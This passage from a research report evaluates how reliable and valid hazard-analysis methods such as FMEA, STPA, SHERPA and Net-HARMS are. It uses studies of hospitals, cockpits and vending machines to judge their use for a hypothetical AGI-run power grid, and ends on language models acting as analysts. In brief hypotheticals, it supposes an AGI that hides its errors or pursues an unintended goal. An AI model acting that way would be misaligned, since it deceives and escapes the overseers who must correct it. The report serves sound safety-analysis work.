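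FRAM has the least evidence behind it. *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model* (Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler, 2022) found no formal tests of the method's reliability or validity, and noted that the quality of its output depends directly on the experts who supply the information. Anyone who uses FRAM on an AI system should have at least two people build the model separately, because there is no published figure for how closely analysts agree.

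### Where the disagreement comes from

None of these studies compared agreement about a real system with agreement about a hypothetical one. The conclusions about AGI below are therefore inferences from the causes of disagreement that researchers found in studies of existing systems.

Differences in the diagrams or maps that analysts draw first do not fully explain why their lists differ. The hospital teams drew similar maps but still listed mostly different failures. In the crash study, everyone received the same diagrams, yet agreement was weak to moderate. The researchers expected that the agreement scores would have been lower if participants had drawn their own.

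The first diagram would probably matter much more for an AGI than for a hospital, because a hospital can check its diagram against actual practice. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), a researcher followed pharmacists on their ward visits for two weeks, spent two days in the laboratories, and arrived at the same main steps as the two teams. An AGI-run electricity grid doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check its diagram this way. An early difference between diagrams also carries through the rest of the analysis, because each task or command gets its own set of prompts.

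Analysts' backgrounds affect the diagram as well as the hazards. The hospital team with four pharmacists included a pharmacy review twice. The other team, which had a laboratory manager, made laboratory analysis a separate step. In a health care study by Igene, Johnson and Long (2022), which *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* also summarises, three teams were more consistent about physical processes than about the organisation above those processes. The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links.

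This cause should also matter more for AGI, because many of the important questions are about the organisations in charge and the AGI's abilities, and few are about equipment that everyone can inspect. In a hospital, daily experience corrects some mistaken beliefs. A pharmacist who thinks nurses always check a patient's identity will eventually see one who doesn't. An engineer with a mistaken belief about AGI has no such experience to correct it, and may hold it throughout the analysis.

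Analysts who agree about the hazards can still produce different lists because they stop at different points. Lauridsen and colleagues include limited time and resources among the reasons risk analyses differ. Both hospital teams finished with exactly 50 failures after six hours of meetings, and the time available may have shaped that total as much as the process did. Analysts of an existing plant can stop once they have covered all its equipment, but analysts of an AGI can always imagine one more ability, so they should agree beforehand on a time limit or a set of cells to cover.

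Wording can make analysts seem to disagree when they don't, and it sometimes hides real disagreement, as with the two failures about laboratory cultures. Engineers have settled names for valves and pumps, but people use words such as "goal" and "control" in several ways when they discuss AGI. One analyst may write that the AGI pursues an unintended goal, and another that its operators specified the wrong goal. A scorer could reasonably count these as one hazard or two.

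One analyst's judgments also vary from month to month, probably more so when the analyst has little experience to draw on. Someone with no settled view on whether an AGI could hide its errors might list that possibility in March and reject it in April.

### Do analysts need to agree?

Ergonomists disagree about how much of this is a fault. In the 2020 discussion by Salmon and colleagues, Neville Stanton argues that a profession that doesn't know whether its methods are reliable or valid can't expect others to take it seriously. *Making ergonomics accountable* (2022) supports Stanton's campaign for tested methods and concludes that ergonomists still have much to do.

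For Stanton, how reliable a method needs to be depends on its use. At a minimum, the expert who created the method should be able to repeat their own results, and at most, anyone with a little training would get the same answer. Large safety-critical projects need high reliability because somebody will have to combine the work of several analysts. When people use a method creatively, Stanton accepts that high reliability may be undesirable because it could restrict the possibilities they consider.

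The methods fall well short of the standard for large projects. In the crash study, no method reached the researchers' acceptable hit rate of 0.80, even with the factors and diagrams supplied. It is less clear whether the newer methods meet Stanton's minimum, because these studies mostly tested people who had recently learned them. The creators of STPA and Net-HARMS could check by analysing one system twice, some months apart, and publishing both lists.

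Demanding agreement also has a drawback, because a method's designers can raise it by leaving analysts less to decide. If analysts must choose from a list of 17 factors, for example, they cannot add others. For an AGI, that could exclude the unfamiliar hazards that an analysis most needs to find. Researchers who report improved agreement should also report whether analysts found fewer kinds of hazard.

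Gemma Read takes a different view, based on a distinction John Annett drew in 2002. Evaluative methods measure something, such as workload or fatigue, and are reliable if independent measurements agree. Analytic methods help people understand a complex system, and Annett considers them reliable when analysts collect data the way the method's underlying model requires. Grabbe and colleagues describe a similar split for validity, in which a sound theory and credibility with users might be enough for an analytic method, but an evaluative one might also need to predict events correctly.

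Annett's standard seems too weak for a hazard list. Both hospital teams followed the steps of FMEA, so both would presumably pass, even though each missed about thirty failures that the other found. The standard would be useful for identifying an STPA analyst who ignored the feedback in the control diagram, but it wouldn't help someone choose between two lists that both follow the rules.

Read's more general point, that a method's purpose should determine what people require of it, holds up better. An incomplete list can still help engineers start a discussion about a design. But if the company cites the same list to a regulator as evidence that it has dealt with the main dangers, it is treating the list as a measurement, and the regulator should ask whether another team would have found the same dangers. The method is the same in both cases, so it makes more sense to base the standard on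 how people use the list than on whether the method is analytic.

Guy Walker goes further than Read, arguing that the traditional idea of reliability suits systems that people understand well enough to formalise, while ergonomics deals largely in concepts that people have constructed. An AGI is not well understood, so Walker's argument is a good reason to expect low agreement about its hazards. A regulator still needs to know how low that agreement is, because it affects how much weight a single list deserves.

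Paul Salmon thinks some disagreement is useful because combining different lists from across an organisation produces a better one. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* found that individuals using Net-HARMS did poorly when compared with an expert analysis, but their pooled lists did significantly better.

If Salmon is right, analysts' lists should differ in line with their jobs. The pharmacists' extra reviews and the laboratory manager's extra step fit this well. The crash study fits it less well, because participants also disagreed with their own earlier work. Its researchers warn that merging unreliable analyses adds false alarms along with hits.

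Two analysts' lists can differ in useful ways and also because of noise. Suppose a nurse and a software engineer each list ten hazards for the hospital's AI scheduler and have three in common, so the engineer adds seven to the nurse's list. Having the nurse repeat the analysis a month later, without looking at the first list, helps to separate the useful differences from the noise.

- If the nurse repeats eight of the original ten items and adds two, the nurse's view is fairly stable. The engineer's seven additions probably reflect different knowledge, as Salmon would expect.
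- If the nurse repeats only four and adds six, a second attempt by the same person has contributed almost as much as a colleague from another department. Most of the difference between the two people is then probably noise.

In the second case, the nurse's new items aren't necessarily wrong, because a person can overlook a real hazard one month and notice it the next. The repeat shows how much a single list depends on the day the analyst wrote it, but someone still has to check each item.

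Even people with different jobs can overlook the same problem. The hospital teams included doctors, nurses, pharmacists, a risk manager and a laboratory manager, but neither team listed missed doses, which Shebl and colleagues found were the most common type of incident that staff had reported with the two antibiotics. Recruiting from different parts of the system is likely to help even less with an AGI. Grid operators, machine learning engineers and regulators know different things about an AGI's surroundings, but none of them has worked with one.

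Stanton's distinction between creative work and work that others must combine suggests how to apply these views to an AGI. Analysts should look for hazards separately, and low agreement between them is acceptable at this stage. Once someone has collected their items, the analysts judge whether each hazard is possible under the written description and whether any two entries mean the same thing. Two people who make these judgements separately should agree closely. If they don't, the description or the definitions are probably too vague, and the team should fix them before anyone relies on the list.

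## Do the predicted hazards turn out to be right?

Some predicted hazards do turn out to be right. When researchers compared predictions with mistakes people had made, a single analyst with a few hours' training typically foresaw between half and two-thirds of the mistakes. Hospital hazard lists did about as well when checked against incident reports. But these analysts were studying machines and work that already existed. None of the studies compared a list written before a system was built with what the system later did.

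The strength of the evidence depends on what the researchers compared the list of predicted hazards with. Observers can record mistakes that the people making them never notice, while incident reports include only problems that somebody noticed and reported. Using an expert's list means comparing one set of predictions with another.

### Mistakes at a ticket machine and a vending machine

Baber and Stanton designed Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI) for devices that people operate one step at a time. The analyst lists the states a device passes through on the way to the user's goal, then draws a grid that pairs each state with every other. A move from one state to another is a predicted mistake if it is possible but doesn't bring the user closer to the goal. On some wristwatches, for example, pulling the knob out one stop lets the wearer change the date, and two stops lets them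 change the time. For someone who wants to change the time, pulling it out only one stop is a predicted mistake.

Baber and Stanton used SHERPA as well as TAFEI in the 1996 study of London Underground ticket machines. They later wrote that they had predicted 10 of the 15 observed kinds of mistake with TAFEI and 12 with SHERPA. In *Error by design*, however, they write that passengers made all 10 of the mistakes predicted with TAFEI but only 9 of the 12 predicted with SHERPA. If passengers made 15 kinds of mistake in all, TAFEI's hit rate is 67% on both accounts, while SHERPA's is 80% on the first and 60% on the second, so it is unclear which method did better.

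Stanton and Baber acknowledge that the study had only two analysts, both experts in the methods. They were the analysts themselves, and Baber had also co-written an earlier account of the observations, so they may have known which mistakes to expect.

In *Validating TAFEI*, Stanton and Baber ran a larger test with people who had never used the method. They asked 72 people, mostly students, to predict the mistakes customers would make when buying a 24p chocolate bar from a vending machine with a 50p coin. Everyone attended a two-hour session on human error. Half then had an hour's training in TAFEI and received a list of the steps in a purchase and a diagram of the machine's states. The researchers compared the predictions with 75 real purchases by customers who did not know anyone was watching.

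The study's text gives 11 observed kinds of mistake, but its tables and list of mistakes show nine. Using nine raises the TAFEI group's first-attempt hit rate from the published 39% to 48%.

| Average per person | Lecture only | TAFEI, first attempt | TAFEI, second attempt | TAFEI, third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 9 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Hit rate | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
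| False alarms | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Sensitivity index | Not reported | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The TAFEI group found about 50% more mistakes than the lecture-only group, without listing more false alarms. Some of that advantage may have come from the list of steps and the diagram, which the lecture-only group did not receive. Analysts normally have to produce these themselves and could get them wrong.

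The improvement after the first attempt is less impressive than it looks, because the attempts were only a week apart and participants could see the record of customers' real mistakes after making their predictions. Even on their third attempt, they missed more than a third of the mistakes. One of the 36 people using TAFEI predicted on the first attempt that customers would push the machine's flap too early, and 14 predicted it on the third. The number predicting that customers would insert coins and walk away also rose, from 11 to 19, even though none of the observed customers had done this.

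Stanton and Baber measured repeat reliability by correlating people's sensitivity scores across attempts. The correlation was 0.46 between the first and second attempts, 0.36 between the first and third, and 0.67 between the second and third. These figures show whether people who scored well once tended to score well again, but not whether they listed the same mistakes. Someone who found four mistakes one week and four different ones the next could get the same score both times.

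People new to SHERPA found more of the vending machine mistakes, about 68% according to Baber and Stanton. But students in an earlier test of SHERPA listed an average of 15 mistakes that no customer had made. Together, these figures imply that about 70% of a typical SHERPA list was false alarms, compared with about a quarter of a TAFEI list. A SHERPA analyst considers up to ten types of error for each action, and a cautious beginner accepts many of them. TAFEI keeps the list short by limiting the analyst to moves between the states in the diagram, but an analyst could easily miss a mistake that involves a state nobody drew.

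### Pilots' errors during a landing

Harris and colleagues tried SHERPA on a more complicated task, an airliner's automatic landing at New Orleans. Their eight analysts were engineering graduates with no expertise in aviation or human factors. The researchers trained them on tasks unrelated to flying, then gave them a breakdown of the landing into 22 subtasks, photographs of the controls and a demonstration on a flight simulator. The analysts predicted the pilots' errors twice, four weeks apart.

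For the benchmark, the researchers used a questionnaire with 70 questions about errors in the same type of aircraft. The 46 pilots who replied averaged more than 6,800 flying hours. They reported 57 types of error that they had made themselves or knew other pilots had made.

One of the most common errors was turning the heading knob instead of the speed knob; 36 of the 46 pilots said they had done this. A published extract from a SHERPA analysis lists this error and gives leaving the approach path as a possible consequence. It rates the error's probability as only "medium", which in SHERPA means that the error has happened once or twice. The analysis therefore identified a real danger but greatly understated how often the error occurred.

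On average, the analysts found a little over half of the benchmark errors at the first attempt. At the second, they found 65%, with an average false alarm rate of 22%. Individual results varied widely. One analyst found 94% of the errors by listing 214 items, 116 of which were false alarms. Another listed 71 items, including 27 false alarms, and found 42%. Much of the difference in hit rate therefore came from how readily each analyst wrote things down. On the sensitivity index, which also accounts for false alarms, these two analysts scored 0.76 and 0.66.

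The same person's results could also change a great deal in a month. The analyst who listed 214 items had listed only 138 the first time. Harris and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.7 between the two attempts, without specifying which figures they correlated. The sensitivity scores in their results table correlate at only about 0.3, although any correlation from eight people is imprecise. They also describe individual validity as about 0.6, while the average scores in the table are 0.68 and 0.71. The table is therefore the better source to cite.

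The benchmark may have made the predictions look better than they were. The researchers wrote many of the questions from the same breakdown of the landing that they gave the analysts, so an error that did not fit the breakdown was less likely to appear in either the questions or the predictions. They reduced this problem by also drawing on observation flights and interviews, and by leaving space for pilots to add errors. But pilots could report only the errors they had noticed and remembered.

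Harris and colleagues argue that a safety-critical industry can accept more false alarms if analysts also find more real errors. Stanton and Baber, writing about consumer devices, warn that too many false alarms could ruin a method's credibility. The two positions are compatible because the consequences of false alarms and missed errors differ between these fields. An airline can check a doubtful error in a simulator, and missing a real one could be fatal. A doubtful AGI hazard may be just as worth recording, but it is much harder to rule out, so doubtful items will pile up.

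### Four methods on the same landing task

The Human Error Template (HET) is a method for predicting errors that a flight deck's design encourages. The analyst takes each step of a task and considers 12 types of error, such as acting too late, using the wrong control or misreading information. If an error is both likely and serious, the step fails. *Predicting design-induced error in the cockpit* (Stanton, Harris and colleagues, 2010) compared HET with SHERPA, HAZOP and HEIST, another error-prediction method. The 37 analysts in the study analysed a landing task.

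Analysts using HET had the most hits and significantly higher sensitivity scores than those using any other method. If the researchers divided the 37 people evenly, about nine used each method, so one unusually good or bad analyst would have influenced the results much less than in a comparison with one person per method.

The test particularly suited HET, because HET's designers wrote its list of error types for flight decks and then tested it on a flight-deck task. HAZOP, by contrast, came from the chemical industry. In *Predicting pilot error* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2009), the same eight researchers also reported that HET gave the most accurate predictions of the four methods. Both papers concern a landing task, so the second result adds little independent support.

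HET's success suggests that prompts written for a particular field work better than general ones. Aviation had decades of errors to base such prompts on. People writing prompts for AGI have no comparable record and can draw only on experience with today's AI systems and human organisations.

### Outdoor activities and hospital incidents

In the original test of Net-HARMS in 2018, Dallat and colleagues applied the method to a five-day camping and rafting programme and compared its predictions with records of real accidents. They concluded that it could identify almost all the risks in the accident data.

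Hutchinson notes in *Identifying risks and emergent risks across sociotechnical systems* that a key focus of Net-HARMS was revealing emergent risks, which come from interactions and are harder to find.

Searching for interactions can make a list very long, and a long list can easily have a high hit rate. If 100 of a list's 1,000 risks match something in the accident records, the list might cover almost every recorded accident, even though the records confirm only 10% of its risks. General wording also makes matches easier. A prediction that somebody will pass on wrong information fits a great many incidents, though a strict scorer might reject some of those matches.

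A prediction that matches no recorded accident may still be right. It may describe an accident that is rare or has not happened yet, or a cause that people seldom write down. Suppose a raft capsizes because a late booking left its guide no time to read the safety briefing. The incident report might mention the rapids and the guide's decision but leave out the booking. Emergent risks are especially likely to go unrecorded like this, so incident reports are a poor test of the most distinctive part of Net-HARMS.

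The researchers who designed Net-HARMS also ran this test, in a field that Dallat had studied in depth. The result shows that knowledgeable people can use the method to cover known accidents. It does not show how well a newcomer would do, or how many of the predictions that matched no accident deserve attention.

Shebl and colleagues made a similar comparison for the two hospital teams that analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin. They searched three years of the hospitals' incident reports and found 52 that involved these antibiotics, of which 22 were within the scope of the analysis. At least one team had listed the type of failure that occurred in 13 of those 22 incidents (59%). Of the remaining nine, seven were missed doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein.

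This percentage would have been 91% (20 of the 22 incidents instead of 13) if either team had thought of missed doses. With so few reports, a hit rate mostly depends on whether the analysts thought of the one or two most common problems. The share of incident types that a list covers is therefore worth reporting alongside the share of incidents.

The reports covered only a small part of what went wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which hospital reporting systems picked up about 6% of the harmful events that reviewers found in patients' records. Another study found that staff spontaneously reported only 1% of prescribing errors. The teams may therefore have correctly predicted many failures that nobody reported, and they may also have missed other unreported failures.

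Underreporting also makes it harder to check how often the failures happen. The teams expected most of the matching failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who filed the reports expected most of them about once a year. The teams may have been too pessimistic, or the staff may not have known how often colleagues had the same problem.

Shebl and colleagues also invited 56 other staff to review the analysis. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One pointed out important failures the teams had missed, including not checking for allergies and not recording the patient's age and weight. A reviewer's suggestions are weaker evidence than incidents, but they can include dangers that nobody has reported yet.

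*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that staff using FMEA at a British radiotherapy centre failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents, so they predicted about two-thirds. That is close to the 59% at the two hospitals, but the similarity may be partly a coincidence, because reporting habits and matching rules can easily differ between hospitals. Both results still suggest that staff who know a process well miss a substantial share of what goes wrong.

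### Four analysts and an expert's list

McCormack and colleagues studied a hypothetical system involving hazardous manual work, so they had no mistakes or incidents to check predictions against. They instead compared four analysts' lists with a benchmark, and the analyst using STPA did best. Only one analyst used each method, so the result may be due to the analyst rather than the method.

The STPA analyst may have been more experienced, more patient or more willing to write down doubtful items. A different person applied each method in this study, so applying a better formula to the same four analyses would not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst.

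The cockpit study illustrates how much results can differ between people using the same method. All eight of its analysts used SHERPA. Suppose a researcher picked four of them at random and treated each as having used a different method. The "best method" would beat the "worst" by an average of 36 percentage points in hit rate at the second attempt. The average gap on the sensitivity index would be about 0.10. A reader who saw only those four results could easily mistake differences between people for differences between methods.

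If the four methods were equally good and the researchers assigned analysts to them at random, STPA would still have a one-in-four chance of getting the highest hit rate. To separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst, researchers need to randomly assign several analysts to each method.

An expert who thinks mainly in terms of commands and feedback would tend to write a benchmark list that resembles an STPA analysis, which would help whoever used STPA. The result is evidence that one STPA analyst came closest to the benchmark, but not that this analyst found the most real hazards.

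### Which conditions carry over to AGI

The better results come from tasks that suit error prediction. Stanton and Baber write that TAFEI assumes that the user has a clear goal, the task has separate steps, and the boundary between person and device is clear. Most applications have involved one user and one device. Beginners can analyse simple systems and experts can analyse complex ones, but Stanton and Baber doubt that a beginner could successfully analyse a complex system.

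The AI-run electricity grid meets some of these conditions, mostly where its human staff are concerned.

| Condition in the studies | On a grid run by an AGI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| The device exists and researchers can watch people use it | Analysts have only a written description | No |
| The task is short and has fixed steps | The AGI would work continuously and might choose its own steps | Only for staff procedures, such as a shutdown |
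| Analysts know what the users are like | Grid operators are familiar, but the AGI is not | For the operators |
| A short list covers most types of error | This is probably true of operators' slips, but nobody knows the AGI's possible failures | For the operators |
| Mistakes are frequent and mild enough to count | The most serious failures may be rare, hidden or irreversible | No |

The evidence applies most clearly to operators' procedures. Suppose staff must switch every power station to manual control before they disconnect the AGI. An analyst using SHERPA would consider whether an operator might skip a station, act too late or carry out the steps in the wrong order. People make these mistakes with many kinds of equipment. The operators already exist, and engineers can build a mock-up of the control panel and watch them use it. Hit rates like those in the cockpit study are plausible for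 this part of the list, as long as the procedure stays the same in the finished system.

They are much less plausible for the AGI's own behaviour. SHERPA's error types describe ways of failing to do what a task requires, but an AGI that keeps prices low by running the electricity grid without reserve capacity might complete every step it was given. TAFEI requires a complete list of the device's states. The vending machine's grid had 78 cells, few enough to check in one sitting, but nobody can write such a list for an AGI that learns and makes its own plans.

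The students were also predicting mistakes on a machine they had all used. Stanton and Baber argue in *Error by design* that an analyst who knows only the method or only the field is unlikely to do well. Their lecture-only group knew the machine but not a structured method, and found less than a third of the mistakes. Analysts of AGI can learn a method such as STPA or Net-HARMS thoroughly, but they cannot have experience with an AGI.

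Analysts of future AI systems can't learn from their errors in the usual way either. After each attempt, the students could compare their predictions with what customers had done. An analyst who writes ten lists of AGI hazards will probably get faster and more consistent, but can't check whether the tenth list is more accurate than the first, because there are no outcomes to compare them with.

A structured method probably also helps with systems that don't exist yet, because working through every step or command can remind an analyst of something they would otherwise have skipped. How much it helps is uncertain, since the main evidence comes from analyses of one vending machine, and the comparison group had neither the diagram nor the list of steps.

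Analysts in these studies found about 60% of the errors. People who missed a third or more of the errors in using a familiar machine, or in their own hospital, would probably miss a larger share of the hazards of an AGI, so it would be a mistake to tell a regulator that a list of AGI hazards is about 60% complete. Anyone who presents such a list should separate the hazards in staff procedures from those in the AGI's own behaviour, and cite these studies only in support of the first group.

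## Combining analysts and estimating what they all missed

A single analyst misses many hazards even on a familiar system, so one remedy is to ask several people and merge their lists. Merging works well for hazards that each person has some chance of noticing. It can't add a hazard that would not occur to any of them, and it also combines everyone's false alarms. The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards the group missed, but for an AGI that estimate could be far too low.

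### Pooling the lists of Net-HARMS users

Dallat and colleagues tested pooling with two groups of Net-HARMS users: people in various jobs across the outdoor activity sector, and human factors researchers. The team compared each participant's list with an expert analysis of the same work system, which Dallat and Salmon wrote and other specialists reviewed. Individuals in both groups did poorly, but pooling the lists raised validity to a level the team calls high.

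The size of the job helps explain why individuals struggled. Dallat's *Beyond Likelihood and Consequence* reports that the team's original analysis of the camping and rafting programme covered 54 tasks, 44 of which came before any boat entered the water, and identified about 200 task risks and 1,400 emergent ones. About 1,200 of the emergent risks came from designing, planning and reviewing the programme. In one of them, staff plan too few vehicles, so none is free when a group needs to evacuate. A raft guide may know little about how the office books vehicles or checks the insurance, and a researcher may know little about either guiding or office work.

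A merged list contains every hit from the lists that went into it, so its hit rate can't be lower than the best individual one. The team's check of the false alarms is more informative. Experts examined items that participants had listed but the benchmark lacked, and concluded that these may be credible risks. If they are, the benchmark was incomplete and the individual scores were too harsh, although "credible" means only that an expert could imagine the event.

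Other results are similar, with one exception. In *Toward the translation of systems thinking methods in patient safety practice*, a healthcare study by Salmon, participants using Net-HARMS also achieved poor validity for both task risks and emergent risks. In Stanton and colleagues' cockpit research, pooling several analysts and methods beat three of the four methods used alone, but not the best one.

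### How much each extra analyst adds

Suppose each analyst has the same chance *p* of finding any given hazard, and one analyst's success does not affect another's. One analyst misses the hazard with probability 1 − *p*, and two both miss it with probability (1 − *p*)². For *n* analysts, the share of hazards that at least one of them finds is:

- Share found = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.3, three analysts find 66% of the hazards and five find 83%.

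Now suppose that nobody can imagine 40% of the hazards, perhaps because they depend on an ability that no existing AI has. The analysts then cannot find more than 60% of the hazards, however many join. In the table below, each analyst has a 0.5 chance of finding each imaginable hazard, so a single analyst still finds 30% of all hazards on average, the same as in the first case.

| Analysts | Every hazard has a 0.3 chance | 40% are unimaginable, the rest have a 0.5 chance |
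|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |

One analyst's hit rate is not enough to tell the two situations apart. When some hazards are unimaginable, five people find nearly all the hazards that analysts can find, and later recruits mostly repeat what is already on the list. The team could easily mistake the lack of new items for a sign that the list is complete.

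The simple formula is too optimistic when some hazards are harder to find than others, even if none are impossible to find. If half the hazards have a 0.5 chance of being found by any one analyst and half have a 0.1 chance, the average is still 0.3, but five analysts find 69% of the hazards on average, not the 83% given by the formula. They find nearly all the easy hazards but fewer than half of the hard ones.

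### False alarms pile up too

The earlier 200-cell example shows what pooling does to the rest of the list. The benchmark had 40 hazards, and the analyst found 24 of them and listed 26 false alarms. Suppose more analysts join who are exactly as good and work independently. On average, their merged list would look like this:

| Analysts | Hits, out of 40 | False alarms | Precision | Sensitivity index |
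|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 26 | 48% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 34 | 48 | 41% | 0.77 |
| 3 | 37 | 66 | 36% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 40 | 94 | 30% | 0.70 |

Going from three analysts to five adds about two hazards and 28 false alarms. With five, the sensitivity index is lower than one analyst's, which may partly explain why the pooled predictions in the cockpit research did not beat the best single method. Real analysts often share mistaken ideas, so their false alarms would probably increase more slowly than this.

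The team could shorten the list by keeping only items that at least two of the three analysts had listed. That would leave about 26 real hazards and 11 false alarms, but it would drop about 11 real hazards that only one analyst had noticed. When a team analyzes an AGI, one analyst may well think of an unusual danger before the others do, so it is better to have someone review the single-analyst items than to drop them automatically.

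### Estimating the number nobody found

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have applied this method, called capture-recapture, to the faults that reviewers find in designs and code, and it also works on two hazard lists.

Suppose one analyst lists 40 hazards, another lists 35, and 20 are on both lists. The second analyst found 20 of the first analyst's 40, which is half. If that half is typical, the second analyst's 35 hazards are also about half of all the hazards, so there are about 70. In general:

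- Estimated total = (first list × second list) / shared items = (40 × 35) / 20 = 70

Together the analysts found 40 + 35 − 20 = 55 different hazards, so the estimated total of 70 implies that both missed about 15. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, chance can shift the estimate when the lists are this short. A standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 56 to 83 hazards in total.

The two hospital teams that analysed vancomycin and gentamicin provide a real example. Each listed 50 failures and 17 were on both lists, so the estimated total is (50 × 50) / 17, or about 147. The teams named 83 different failures, which would be 56% of that total. They had also listed the failures behind 59% of the relevant incidents in the incident reports. The two percentages are close, but this may be luck, because one is a share of failure types and the other is a share of incidents. The estimate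 also does not identify the missing failures, so it would not have led either team to missed doses.

Capture-recapture depends on several assumptions, which hazard lists can easily break:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer recognises every match | Two people describe one hazard in different words | Too high |
| Every item is a real hazard | Each list has its own false alarms | Too high |
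| Both analysts study the same system | One works from a newer description | Usually too high |
| All hazards are equally easy to find | Both analysts notice the obvious ones | Too low |
| One analyst's findings are unrelated to the other's | Both have read the same literature | Too low |

The choice of what counts as a match can by itself change the estimated total a great deal. The London warfarin workshops listed 72 and 61 risks. The reported overlap was 14% for full matches, or about 16 shared risks, which gives an estimated total of about 275. Counting partial matches as well raises the number of shared risks to about 29 and lowers the estimate to about 150.

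The biggest problem with using capture-recapture for AGI hazards is that analysts have read the same literature. Suppose an AGI really has 120 hazards, of which published work discusses 70. Two analysts each list the hazards they remember from this literature. One lists 40, the other lists 35, and 20 appear on both lists. Capture-recapture gives a total of 70, which is correct for the hazards in the literature. The estimate omits the other 50 because neither analyst could have listed them from memory of the literature. The analysts have listed 55 different hazards between them, so they would conclude that they had missed about 15 when they had missed 65.

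Analysts of frontier AI companies are likely to have this problem because they rely on the same public documents. Carlucci and colleagues found that those documents contain a good deal about access controls, monitoring and code review, but much less about who sets the policies behind them. Two outside analysts would therefore probably find many of the same hazards in the well-documented areas, and this overlap would lower the estimated total number of hazards.

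Recruiting people with different jobs can cause the opposite error. A grid operator and a machine learning engineer may list few of the same items because they know about different things, which pushes the estimate up. If they share none, the formula divides by zero. It helps to include two people from the same profession and report separate estimates for that pair and for a mixed pair.

If the estimated number of missed hazards is still large after someone has checked the matching and removed obvious false alarms, there is good reason to keep looking. But a small estimate is not good evidence that a list of AGI hazards is nearly complete.

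### AI models as analysts

AI models can produce extra lists with little effort, so they are an obvious way to enlarge a pool, but early results were mixed. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a water heater. Each question paired a command with an STPA prompt, such as whether turning the heater on too early could make the water hotter than 90°C. Two experienced STPA users marked every word of the answers as useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

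Of the 78 answers, 64% contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained something incorrect. Performance worsened as the heater became more complicated, with incorrect material rising from about a tenth of the words for the simplest version to over a third for the most complex. Diemert and Weber had also told ChatGPT that there were no other dangerous events. In trials without that sentence, it brought up others, such as the water in the tank freezing. The instruction simplified the experiment but ruled out the kind of suggestion that would be most useful when combining analysts' findings.

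Later tools automated more of the analysis. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, used language models to complete parts of real STPA analyses by engineers and researchers, and reported high accuracy. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), five models from different companies each carried out STPA on a car's emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The software created a slot for every combination of command and prompt, and the model either filled in the slot or explained why the combination did not apply.

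The models listed very different numbers of unsafe commands. GPT-4o averaged 45 per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. When the researchers repeated the work with four of the models, the counts were mostly steady from run to run, though the commands listed could still have differed.

Agreement between models depended heavily on how their hazards were compared. When two OpenAI models analysed the same system, about 20% of their hazards matched when compared by shared words, but 71% matched when software compared their meanings. The models from different companies also listed much the same losses for the braking system, including deaths, damaged vehicles, legal costs and drivers' loss of trust.

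Another part of the study shows how correlated analysts affect capture-recapture, because the correct total was known. Two Claude models analysed the hazard analysis tool itself, and a keyword scan checked their work for 21 principles of safe analysis. Claude Opus 4.8 covered 17 and Claude Sonnet 4 covered 16, with 15 in common, so together they covered 18. The formula estimates a total of (17 × 16) / 15, or about 18, which implies that they missed nothing, but they missed three. The numbers are small, and the task was easier than finding unknown hazards because both models received the principles in their instructions. Still, the estimate was too low, as shared knowledge would make it.

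In this test, using a better model helped more than adding a second one. Opus covered 17 principles and Sonnet added only one more, while two weaker OpenAI models together covered 12.

None of this shows whether AI models find hazards that people miss, because a benchmark of engineers' own analyses doesn't count new ones. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems (2026)* has a similar limitation, because it judged AI-written accident scenarios by their resemblance to past events. The paper acknowledges that a plausible event may resemble none of them, and it recommends the tool as an addition to the standard methods. In a better test, experts would judge a mix of possible hazards that only an AI listed and ones that only one person listed, without knowing the source of each.

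### Why ten runs of one model are not ten analysts

The same AI model can produce a different list of problems each time it is run. The best figures come from software security, where researchers ask AI models to find weaknesses in code. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), an AI agent scanned the same software ten times with identical settings. Each run reported between 125 and 147 possible weaknesses. Together, the runs reported 243 different ones, of which only 56 appeared in every run.

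Repeating the scan helped. On average, three runs together produced 76% of the 243 findings, and five produced 86%. Even the shortest run produced 51%. Three independent analysts with that hit rate would together have found 88%, and five would have found 97%. The runs produced fewer because some findings came up in every run while others came up only once or twice.

The 243 are also limited to what this model could find with this set-up. The researchers point out that repetition can recover something the model overlooked on one run, but cannot make up for knowledge it lacks. In the pooling formula, *p* is zero for weaknesses that the model would need that knowledge to find, however many times it is run.

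Extra runs also add doubtful items faster than established ones. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0 (2026)* compared AI reports with weaknesses identified by the security company Snyk's own scanner. Of the 158 scanner findings that the models matched, 85% appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 reports that matched no scanner finding, 14% appeared in all five runs and half appeared in only one. Some of these unmatched reports may be real weaknesses that the scanner missed. Keeping only the findings that recurred would leave mostly weaknesses that the scanner had already identified.

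Some models repeat themselves exactly, which can be more misleading. In *When Stability Fails (2026)*, models chose genes from a dataset, and repeated runs with the same prompt agreed perfectly, but small changes in the prompt's wording often changed their choices a lot. If a model listed the same 40 hazards twice, capture-recapture would estimate a total of (40 × 40) / 40 = 40 hazards, implying that none were missed.

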